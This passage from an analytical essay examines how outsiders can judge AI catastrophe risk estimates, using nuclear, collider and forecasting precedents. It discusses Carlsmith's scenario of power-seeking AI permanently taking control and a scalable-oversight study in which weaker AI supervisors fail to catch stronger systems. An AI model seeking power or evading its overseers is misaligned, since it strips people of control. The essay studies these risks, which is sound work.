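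The same arithmetic gives a rule for reading a clean record. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* trials, the highest failure rate *p* that would still have had a 5% chance of producing that record satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For large *n*, *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By the early 1970s, American reactors had run for 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, which was still consistent with a rate as high as one meltdown every 67 reactor-years.

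The rule gives an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it, because a clean record also fits a rate of zero.

For AI, the limit is too high to be useful. About four years have passed since ChatGPT's release without an AI catastrophe. The shortcut is inaccurate for so few trials, but the exact formula allows a yearly risk of up to 53%. Lowering the limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. The risk would also have to stay the same each year, but AI has changed every year. For extinction, the rule doesn't work at all, because nobody would be left to record a failure.

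### The missing reference class

Some AI events are rare per query but still occur in large numbers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), researchers forecast how often a language model would receive queries especially likely to trigger a particular output, even when their test set contained no such query. They extrapolated from the queries they had and compared the forecasts with what happened on more queries. Their average error on a logarithmic scale was about 0.8, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for a more conventional statistical method. A company that forecasts such rates can build a useful track record, because the model will answer millions more queries of the same kind, which the company can use to check its forecasts.

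The main obstacle to checking estimates of AI catastrophe is that nobody can assign a 1% chance of catastrophe to each of 300 worlds and then count how many survive. A better scoring rule would not remove this obstacle.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think the problem goes deeper, because nobody can list the AI catastrophes to which probabilities should apply. They suggest that some teams write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they estimate their likely losses from a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, with the street corner and wind speed specified. The proposal would probably uncover dangers that analysts had missed. But in the Atlanta exercise, insurers assume the bomb goes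 off and estimate only the damage. For AI, underwriters would also have to estimate the probability, and they have no more past cases to work from than anyone else.

### Doubt about low estimates

None of this favours people who think the risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance *if the report's argument is sound*. Writing *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for a sound argument, the full probability is

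$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Assuming only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is generous to the report. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and most mistakes never lead to a retraction.

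The chance of a flaw is surely much higher for AI, and its effect depends on the size of the estimate. If an argument about AI has an even chance of being wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is wrong, an estimate of 10% falls to 5.5%, while an estimate of one in a million rises to 0.5%, or 5,000 times as high. Ord and colleagues point out that extremely high estimates fall for the same reason. The calculation shows that nobody should trust the estimate of one in a million, but it doesn't establish that 0.5% is right, because the 1% is itself a guess.

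In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, Aryeh Englander applied this point to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claims. They call policies that restrict AI development unnecessary and say such policies would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. Englander asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The question is fair, because a claim that a policy raises a risk is also a forecast without a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom should carry the burden of proof, but that is a principle about government and doesn't make a low estimate more accurate.

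They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives zero to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a number from the high end of their range. But under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect to score best by reporting the average of their range, weighted by how likely they think each value is. A forecaster might be 90% sure that a risk is one in a million and think there is a 10% chance that it is one in ten. The average is about 1%, far above the value the forecaster thinks most likely. Yet if a well-calibrated forecaster faced many such questions, about 1% of the events would happen, so an estimate can look exaggerated and still be correct.

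### Smaller harms and milestones

Forecasters can build a record on events that might come before a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think success at predicting AI milestones is good evidence of skill at predicting further milestones, provided the question means what readers think it means. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it had little bearing on policy.

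Superforecasters earned their reputation in tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies, with more than 400 questions over four years. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that their team's Brier scores, which measure forecasting error, were 25% to 70% lower than its competitors'. The organisers chose questions about events that specialists gave between a 10% and a 90% chance, such as whether the Assad regime would fall in 2013. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and they say nobody knows how quickly. Philip Tetlock led the research and has every reason to defend the superforecasters, so this admission deserves a lot of weight.

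They still think the record is useful, because smaller events can give early warning of large ones and governments cannot prepare for every imagined danger. An estimate of a catastrophe could start with an event that forecasters can be good at predicting. If a major AI-assisted cyberattack has a 30% chance of happening, and a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe if it does, the risk by that route is 3%. A good record supports only the 30%. If the 10% could be anything from 0.1% to 50%, the risk could be anything from 0.03% to 15%.

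Scores for forecasts of the *size* of a harm can also fail to reveal disagreement about the worst outcomes. Two forecasters might agree about next year's losses from AI, except that one adds a one-in-a-billion chance of losses with no upper limit. Their expected scores would be almost the same, although they disagree completely about how bad things could get. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that any proper scoring rule can give almost the same expected score to forecasts with arbitrarily large differences of this sort.

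### Forecasters who predict each other

If a forecast's outcome won't be known in time, the forecast might be scored against other people's forecasts instead. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing people with strong records into two separate teams and paying each person according to how close they come to the other team's median answer. If everyone expects the other team to try hard to be accurate, the best way to match its median is to do the same.

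That expectation is essential. Suppose three people must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if they agree. They could win by all doing the research and saying 500 million, or by all skipping it and saying zero. Karger and colleagues reason that one participant whom everyone knows to be diligent is enough to rule out the second option, as long as diligent people would reach the same answer.

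The researchers tested the method on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast things like temperatures, share prices and Covid cases a few weeks ahead. People paid for matching a panel of superforecasters were about as accurate as people paid for matching the outcome, and both groups did better than people with no incentive to be accurate. When the researchers graded whole ranges instead of middle values, the group paid for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group paid for matching the outcome. This is a good result for the method, but the superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize based on the real outcomes. In a forecast of extinction, neither team's reward depends on the real outcome.

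A second study shows that forecasters can agree closely and still be inaccurate. In August 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 Covid policies would save. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for total US Covid deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, but the country had already recorded nearly 317,000 by the end of that September. In a later survey, most respondents said they had always reported their true beliefs, but seven out of 19 said they sometimes had not.

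Supporters of reciprocal scoring have good reasons to look beyond ordinary scores. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), a later paper from the same line of research, notes that feedback on questions about existential risk is slow and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. But Narayanan and Kapoor object that reciprocal scoring solves neither the reference-class problem nor the difficulty of grading rare events. They also warn that the published medians from the 2022 tournament are now an obvious target for forecasters to converge on. If a future panel's estimates lie closer together, an official should ask what new evidence led the forecasters to change them.

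### What a record can support

Before relying on a forecasting record, an outsider should ask which questions it covers. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 events a 50% chance of happening within five years. Halfway through, about 25 have happened, and the rest are unsettled because their deadlines haven't passed. Anyone who grades only the settled questions will see that every event happened and conclude that the forecasts were far too low. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) reports a simulation of 100,000 events in which even a perfect forecaster's probabilities look too low until every deadline has passed. The 2022 tournament's question about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad may have a little of this bias, because it was settled early when the event happened.

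Winning a contest can also be misleading. If 20 questions all depend on one evenly balanced election, an honest forecaster says 50% to each and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who treats the election as certain gets either 0, the best score, or 1, the worst. The gambler does worse on average but beats the honest forecaster half the time, and among many gamblers one will probably come first. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* quotes the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. Gambling is much less likely to produce good results in several separate periods.

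Suppose a superforecaster whose record passes these checks, with hundreds of graded answers, gives a 40% chance that a government will block an AI release next year, and an analyst with no record gives 70%. An official has good reason to lean towards 40%. If the same two people put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4% and 3%, the record is hardly any reason to prefer the lower figure. Extinction is far rarer than the events on which the superforecaster was graded, and no particular view of long-term risk went with better accuracy on the Forecasting Research Institute's settled questions. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust forecasting specialists over AI experts if they had to choose, but the AI experts did better on the AI questions settled so far.

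The official also can't conclude that 3% is right or that both people are merely guessing. Someone who has forecast well for years is probably good at weighing evidence and noticing when a question is ambiguous, so their explanation of the 0.4% is worth reading carefully, even though their record can't show that the number is right.

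## What can an outsider tell from reading an estimate?

Someone who can't audit a risk estimate or rely on the forecaster's record can still read the document that contains it. Many bad estimates have faults that a patient reader can find without using statistics. But readers also make mistakes, even with very simple probabilities.

### How politicians and officials read probabilities

In the winter of 2021–22, pollsters asked 101 British members of parliament how likely it is that two tosses of a coin will both come up heads. The Royal Statistical Society's *New RSS survey tests statistical skills of MPs* reports that 52% correctly answered 25%, while 32% said 50%. In 2011, only 40% were right. With about a hundred MPs in each survey, the improvement could be partly luck. The method also changed from in-person interviews, as the statistician Anthony Masters explains in *Behind the numbers*,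 to an online survey. The public did worse than the MPs, with one in four of 2,001 adults answering correctly in the Royal Statistical Society's *Heads or tails?* (2022).

The chance of getting two heads in two coin flips is 25%, which is 50% multiplied by 50%. AI risk models multiply the probabilities of the steps in an attack in the same way. A legislator who thinks the chance of two heads is 50% will probably also overestimate the chance that a criminal completes five difficult steps in a row.

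The MPs did much worse on a question about a virus test. They were told only that one in 1,000 people without the virus get a positive result, then asked how likely it was that someone who tested positive had the virus. The polling firm Savanta (2022) reported that 16% saw that they did not have enough information. They also needed to know how common the virus was. Suppose 100,000 people take the test, and it detects every infection. If 100 of them are infected, there will also be about 100 false positives, so a person who tests positive has a 50% chance of being infected. If 10,000 are infected, there will be about 90 false positives, and the chance is 99%. Much of a lay reader's task in judging an AI risk estimate is also to notice when a figure is missing.

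Officials may take little notice of uncertainty even when a document states it. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to test how people respond to studies of development programmes. Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain about the programmes than researchers and development staff did, although they said they knew the programmes less well. Participants changed their minds more after good news than after bad. The width of a result's confidence interval (its range of plausible values) made relatively little difference to them, a habit Vivalt calls "variance neglect" in a post of that title.

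Ignoring an estimate's typical error can lead to large mistakes. Suppose an official expects AI to raise fraud losses by 2% and thinks that guess is typically off by 2 percentage points. A study then finds a rise of 10%. The usual rule weights each figure by one over the square of its typical error. If the study is typically off by 1 point, the official should move to 8.4%, but if it is typically off by 4 points, the official should move only to 3.6%. Someone who ignores the error would move equally far in both cases. A minister who wants AI companies to invest may well welcome a low risk estimate, and should read it with extra care for that reason.

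Some of these habits may take little effort to improve. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments.

### Words or numbers

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of working. In their written report to President Kennedy, they said only that it had "a fair chance of success". Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount that the report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. Each man thought he understood the phrase, so neither had any reason to ask the other what it meant.

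Some organisations publish lists that give a range of probabilities for each term, such as "likely". A list helps less if its ranges differ from how people already use the terms. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built lists from evidence about what people take each term to mean. Readers understood these better than the official lists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence.

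An official who receives an AI company's rating of "low" should look for the company's definition and write its range into the text wherever the word appears. Without a definition, the official can tell only that the company thinks this risk is smaller than the ones it calls "moderate".

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. Although decisions in a survey are not real ones, this is decent evidence against some officials' worry that numbers encourage rash decisions by making guesses look like knowledge.

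However, when the professionals estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate ones. Asking an AI panel for percentages may therefore make government ministers more careful but also make the panel less careful.

### What might happen, to whom and by when?

An estimate should state the event, the period and the population it covers. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for AI safety, found a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. A reader can't tell whether humanity would die out or only be in danger of it, whether the 90% applies to one system or to all of them, or what period it covers.

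Tegmark and three of his students are more careful in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), the paper behind the article. They consider a process in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. If *p* is the chance of permanently losing control each time developers go through this process, and *τ* is the time between one occasion and the next, the chance of having lost control reaches 50% after

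$$t_{1/2} = \tau\,\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

If *p*, the risk on each independent occasion, is 10%, the chance of harm reaches 50% after about 6.6 occasions. That takes more than six years if developers do it once a year, but less than seven months if they do it every month. A reader who knows only the 10% could be wrong about how soon this happens by a factor of twelve.

A risk figure can also change meaning when someone reuses it with a different unit, such as each new model instead of AI development as a whole. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a risk of up to 2% that continued AI development causes human extinction. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried a separate 2% risk, extinction would become more likely than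 not after 35 releases, and several companies now release models every year.

Readers can easily overlook which AI systems an estimate covers. A company's estimate usually covers only its own model, so ten companies could each truthfully report a 1% risk of causing a disaster while the country faced a combined risk of nearly 10%.

### Ranges and digits

A good estimate comes with a range and the probability that the truth lies inside it. The number of digits should fit that range. If a report gives 12.4% with a plausible range of 3% to 40%, the ".4" adds nothing, and it would be more honest to write "roughly 10%". Extra digits often mean only that nobody rounded the computer's output.

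An estimate's digits can also summarize forecasters' answers accurately without reflecting how precisely forecasters can judge the risk. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%. Both digits are correct for the median, but they are not evidence that forecasters can distinguish a 0.38% chance of extinction from a 0.5% one.

Readers will find it harder to tell from the page whether a range is too narrow, as it was in the Reactor Safety Study. One rough check is to compare the range with how much informed people disagree. The middle half of the AI experts in the tournament gave answers between 0.25% and 12%, a nearly fiftyfold spread. A report that puts the same risk between 2% and 4% should explain what its writers know that those experts did not.

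A careful reader would have found nothing wrong with the digits in "three in a million," one of the best-known risk figures in science. It has only one significant digit, which makes it sound suitably modest.

### Three in a million

Tegmark told The Guardian that AI companies have to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system. He and his students call this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, who directed the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory. Compton and his colleagues supposedly calculated the chance that the first nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, found it small enough and went ahead with the July 1945 test.

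*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives the figure as less than three in 100,000, while the newspaper gives it as slightly less than one in three million, about ninety times smaller. Anyone who compared the two would know that at least one was wrong. The paper also calls the story apocryphal, then says in the next sentence that the estimate made Compton support the test.

The figure traces back to a 1959 piece in *The American Weekly*, fourteen years after the test, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the paragraph. Compton told Buck he would not continue the project if the chance of vaporising the earth was more than "approximately three in one million". Buck added: "Calculation proved the figures slightly less". Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow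 Up the World* also presents the number as a condition for going ahead.

Three in a million was therefore a risk *threshold*, the most that Compton would accept, and Buck gives no figure for the risk itself. It is suspicious that the calculated risk of something nobody had ever tried should come out just below the limit. Later writers turned the limit into a result, and some of them also miscopied it:

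| Year | Source | Figure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Pearl Buck | 3 in 1 million | Compton's limit, with the risk "slightly less" |
| 1975 | Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist | 3 in 1 million | The risk |
| 2023 | Horgan | 1 in 3 million | The risk, "slightly less" |
| 2025 | *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* | 3 in 100,000 | An upper limit on the risk |
| 2025 | The Guardian | 1 in 3 million | The risk, "slightly less" |

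The science writer John Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023) includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller had suggested that the heat of a bomb might make the nitrogen in the air fuse, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction. Bethe did the calculation and found this "incredibly unlikely". He thought Compton had never seen this calculation or the better ones that followed.

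Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in 1946. They compared the energy that burning nitrogen would produce with the energy it would lose as radiation. Losses exceeded gains at every temperature, so the fire would go out. In a comment that Horgan published, the historian Alex Wellerstein notes that losses were only about 1.6 times gains at one temperature, a margin the three physicists found uncomfortably small. But that temperature was tens of billions of degrees, far hotter than any bomb they had in mind could make the air.

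A ratio of 1.6 is a safety margin, not a probability. Converting it into a probability requires a guess about how wrong the ratio might be. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that gains really exceed losses is about 0.4 in a million when the ratio is typically off by 10%, three in a million when it is off by 11%, and 5,000 in a million when it is off by 20%. There is no sign that anyone did this calculation in the 1940s, and anyone doing it today could get almost any answer by adjusting the guess about the error.

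In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) found nothing in the 1946 report from which anyone could derive a risk figure. When he asked Bethe about the number through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe had written in an earlier reply to Dudley, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Kent thinks Compton probably did give the number, since Compton never corrected Buck.

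An outsider can also check dates. Häggström quotes the 1946 report's closing remark that the complexity of the argument "makes further work on the subject highly desirable", then writes that the project went on with the 1945 test despite this remaining doubt. The physicists may well have had the same doubt before the test, but a remark from a year later can't show what they believed then.

It is still reasonable to calculate the danger before building something. The Manhattan Project did so, and physicists repeated the work in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and again in the 1970s, reaching the same conclusion each time. They relied on a physical reason why the fire would go out, which other physicists could check. The precedent therefore supports asking AI companies for that kind of argument more than it supports asking them for a percentage.

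Tegmark's 90% is also hard to trace. The paper describes simplified games in which one AI system tries to catch or resist another that is much more capable. At a gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating scale, the supervisor's estimated chance of success ranges from 9.4% in one game to 51.7% in another, so supervision fails between 48% and 91% of the time. In the game with the best result, a supervisor that guessed at random would succeed half the time. The paper proposes using such success rates to estimate the risk of losing control once researchers have tested the framework in realistic settings. The 91% is close to Tegmark's figure, but it is the failure rate in one simplified game.

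### Limits that look like estimates

People can also misquote an upper limit on a risk as an estimate. Around 2000, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, near New York, might create "strange matter" that would consume the planet. Physicists replied that if this could happen, natural collisions in space would destroy stars more often than astronomers observe. One team used this argument to calculate that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was *below* 2 in 100 million.

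The team added that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, which is 50 million ten-year periods. If the risk in each period were at the limit of 2 in 100 million, the expected number of destroyed planets would be one, and the chance of losing the earth at some point would be about 63%. A second team described the same limit as 100 million times below the value that safety required, but multiplying the limit by 100 million gives a probability of 200%, which is impossible.

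Kent pointed out these errors, and the second team removed its reassurances. He also restated the limit in a form that is easier to judge, as Feynman did with daily shuttle launches. With six billion people alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million means 120 expected deaths. Kent accepted that the theoretical arguments against strange matter were generally regarded as convincing, so the collider was probably quite safe. But he understood that the American government had approved it based partly on the faulty first version, and he knew of no attempt to get approval again.

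AI companies can produce limits of the same kind from a run of tests in which nothing goes wrong.

### What the estimate leaves out

In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to explode with the force of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It exploded with the force of 15 million, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the theory well but had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, which produced most of the energy.

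A reader could not have discovered the lithium reaction, but readers can check whether an estimate lists what the modellers knowingly left out and the likely effect of each omission. The 1946 report on the atmosphere did this well. Where it was unclear how easily nitrogen would react, the report assumed that it reacted more easily than expected, so most errors would have made the danger look greater than it was. Readers can judge much less from an AI report that omits some kinds of attack without mentioning whether this lowers the total.

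Nobody can list the mistakes they haven't noticed. But the formula that Ord and colleagues use to allow for flawed arguments still puts a floor under the risk:

$$P(X) \ge P(X \mid \text{not } A) \times P(\text{not } A).$$

In words, the risk is at least the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were. The floor is then 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 in a million. Adding the report's own figure gives about 11 in a million. With the same assumptions, other estimates change as follows:

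| Report's figure | Figure after allowing for error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 11 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | About 10 in a million |
| Impossible | 10 in a million |

A reported probability hardly matters if it is below the floor, which is the chance that the analysis is flawed multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which considers how judges should treat such figures, mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on catastrophic risks. Even if both chances were one in a billion, the floor would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times as high as 10⁻⁴⁰.

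To show how common errors are, Ord and colleagues cite retracted papers, hospital studies in which staff got 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. An argument with more steps also has more chances for error. The Brookhaven limit depended on about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

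The safety argument did contain a flaw. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. Their corrected argument put an even lower limit on the risk, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean there is danger.

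The floor matters when there is a plausible route to disaster. It doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though no proof of safety is perfect. Ord and colleagues argue that nobody knows of a way for a pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

A reader who doesn't want to guess the chance of disaster if a safety argument is flawed can work backwards from the highest risk society would accept. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, that allows a risk of about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the collider would meet the limit only if the chance of disaster given a flaw was less than 0.15%. The reader can then ask the report's writers why they believe the chance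 is that low.

The best way to lower the floor is to add a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Physicists argued that any black hole the collider made would evaporate at once. They also argued that if black holes did not evaporate, cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain dense stars that still exist. If two unrelated arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the floor in the example falls from 10 in a million to 1 in 100 million. A second safety report on an AI model would lower the floor much less if the same staff based it on the same tests as the first.

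The floor is most useful for checking claims that a risk is "negligible" or "very low". Companies may use these words even when nobody has the evidence to say that the risk is smaller than one in a thousand.

### What a careful numerologist could pass

A consultant might privately believe that no evidence determines the risk of an AI catastrophe, but still agree to supply a number. She might write that AI has a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, with a plausible range of 0.5% to 25%. She might also name the experts she asked, label every other input as an assumption and list the dangers she left out.

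Her report states the event, the period and the population. It gives a wide range, the estimate is no more precise than that range justifies, and 4% is far above any likely floor. The report would pass these checks just as easily if the estimate were 1% or 15%. But she has had to admit that the estimate consists entirely of opinions and assumptions, and a minister who reads that will know how much weight to give the 4%.

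A less honest consultant could hide opinions behind a measurement by citing an AI system's exact score on a hacking test, then multiplying it by a guess that affects the total far more. Readers should therefore check where the most influential input came from, but the published estimate may not show which input that is, and often only the modellers can find out.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of sound estimates and 60% of numerological ones pass all these checks, and that a reader starts by thinking the two kinds are equally common. The probability that an estimate is sound then rises only from 50% to 60% if it passes, but drops to 20% if it fails.

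A reader can make the checks stricter by making the number ten times larger or smaller and seeing whether the reasons still fit. The record of earlier rockets that Feynman cited, with about 1 failure in 25 flights, would not support a rate of 1 in 250. The consultant's reasons for 4% would probably fit 0.4% with little rewriting. Changing "three in one million" to "three in one thousand" in Buck's paragraph would make Compton seem more reckless, but a reader would notice no other difference.

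## Which tests can an outsider ask the modellers to run?

Anyone can multiply a published estimate by ten and check whether the reasons given for it still fit. The modellers can go further by changing the inputs and rerunning the estimate. Someone who could never build the model can usually understand the results, so an official mainly needs to know which runs to ask for. A philosopher's six-step calculation and a computer model that outsiders publicly scrutinised show what the results can look like.

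### Six steps to 5%

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first released in 2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that can plan, understand their own situation and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists scientific research, engineering, persuasion and military strategy among these tasks.

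Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The last column shows the overall probability if only that step's probability rises by ten percentage points, or to 100% for the sixth step.

| Step | Carlsmith's figure | New total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 5.9% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 5.8% |
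| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 6.4% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 5.9% |
| 5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 6.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Carlsmith's figures multiply to about 5%, and changing any one of them by ten points makes little difference to the total. Even if step 3 were certain, the total would be only 13%. Someone who accepts these six steps but puts the risk at 50% must disagree with Carlsmith about the probability of at least four of them, and an official who hears both estimates can ask which ones.

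The test also separates disagreements about danger from disagreements about progress. A reader who is certain that companies will build such systems can set the first two steps to 100%. The total then doubles to about 10%, even though the reader agrees with Carlsmith about every later step. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his own estimate to above 10%.

### Changing everything together

Raising the probabilities of the first five of Carlsmith's six steps by ten points each, and the last to 100%, gives an overall estimate of about 13%. Lowering all six by ten points gives 1.6%. On questions like these, 65% would be hard to defend over 55% or 75%, so a reader should treat the 5% estimate as a range at least as wide as under 2% to 13%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his steps, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

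He also drew the inputs at random, which narrowed the range, but warned that this missed some of the correlations between them. If each of the six steps is equally likely to be too low or too high, and the errors are unrelated, all six will be too low only 1 time in 64. If the errors all depend on whether the person answering is an optimist, all six will be too low half the time. An official who receives a narrow range should ask whether the modellers allowed for correlations between the inputs.

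Modellers often change only one input at a time because it takes little computation. The statistician Andrea Saltelli and colleagues object that this leaves most combinations of inputs untested. If two inputs are the sides of a square, changing one at a time from the middle traces a cross and never reaches the corners, where both are extreme. With six inputs, every point tested this way lies inside a ball that fills only 8% of the box of possible combinations. With ten inputs, the ball fills 0.25%.

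An outsider can also ask the modellers to rank the inputs by how much each affects the result. One method, the Shapley value, averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change. Suppose step 3 rises from 40% to 50% and step 4 from 65% to 75%, so that their product rises from 26% to 37.5%. Step 3 adds 6.5 points if it changes first and 7.5 if it changes second, an average of 7. Step 4 adds an average of 4.5. Jackson and colleagues, in their paper on the workshop of 22 experts, suggest checking whether the ranking stays the same when different people supply the inputs. A stable ranking shows only that the model is internally coherent, but it can help a government decide what to study first even when the overall estimate is in doubt.

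### Do long chains make a risk look small?

One objection to Carlsmith's method is that almost anything looks unlikely if you divide it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People dislike giving probabilities close to 100%. If ten steps each have a true probability of 98%, the total is 82%, but a cautious person who says 90% for each step gets 35%. People may also estimate later steps without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened. If AI systems have already done enormous damage by seeking power, humanity is probably worse at controlling them than we would assume today, so step 5 should get a higher probability than it would on its own. A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same disaster.

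Carlsmith partly addressed this by redoing his estimate in three steps instead of six, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this did little to remove the bias, because by then he was used to thinking in six steps. The test would have been better if someone who had never seen the six steps had done it.

A second reply is that the bias can go in the opposite direction, because a detailed story often seems more likely than it is. People also tend to be bad at mental multiplication, like the MPs who said the chance of two heads in a row was 50% rather than 25%. A long chain at least forces the modeller to do the multiplication.

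Neither side can show that its bias is the larger one in general, but modellers can test for bias in a particular estimate by reversing the question. Suppose a good outcome also needs six things to go right, and the same person gives each of them an 80% chance. The chance of a good outcome is then 26%, which leaves a 74% chance of a bad one. If that person's original chain gave a 5% chance of a bad outcome, much of the estimate comes from how the question was framed.

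### The model behind AI 2027

In April 2025, a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The story came with several technical appendices, including a model that forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The model produced dates, not probabilities of harm, but anyone who expects the danger to come from very capable AI needs a date like this.

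The simpler of its two versions started from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures how long tasks take a skilled person and whether an AI can do them. An AI's *time horizon* is the length of the longest tasks it completes 80% of the time, which the modellers set at 15 minutes for early 2025. They expected it to double within 4.5 months. They put about 40% probability on the doublings continuing at that pace, and about 40% on each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Nikola Jurkovic, one of the two main forecasters, thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 1.5 months, while the other, Eli Lifland, said ten years. The model then added a few months for the AI to become cheap, and shortened the whole forecast to account for AI speeding up AI research.

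On the accelerating curve, if *T* is the first doubling time and *a* is the reduction at each doubling, *n* doublings take

$$t = T\,\frac{1-(1-a)^n}{a}.$$

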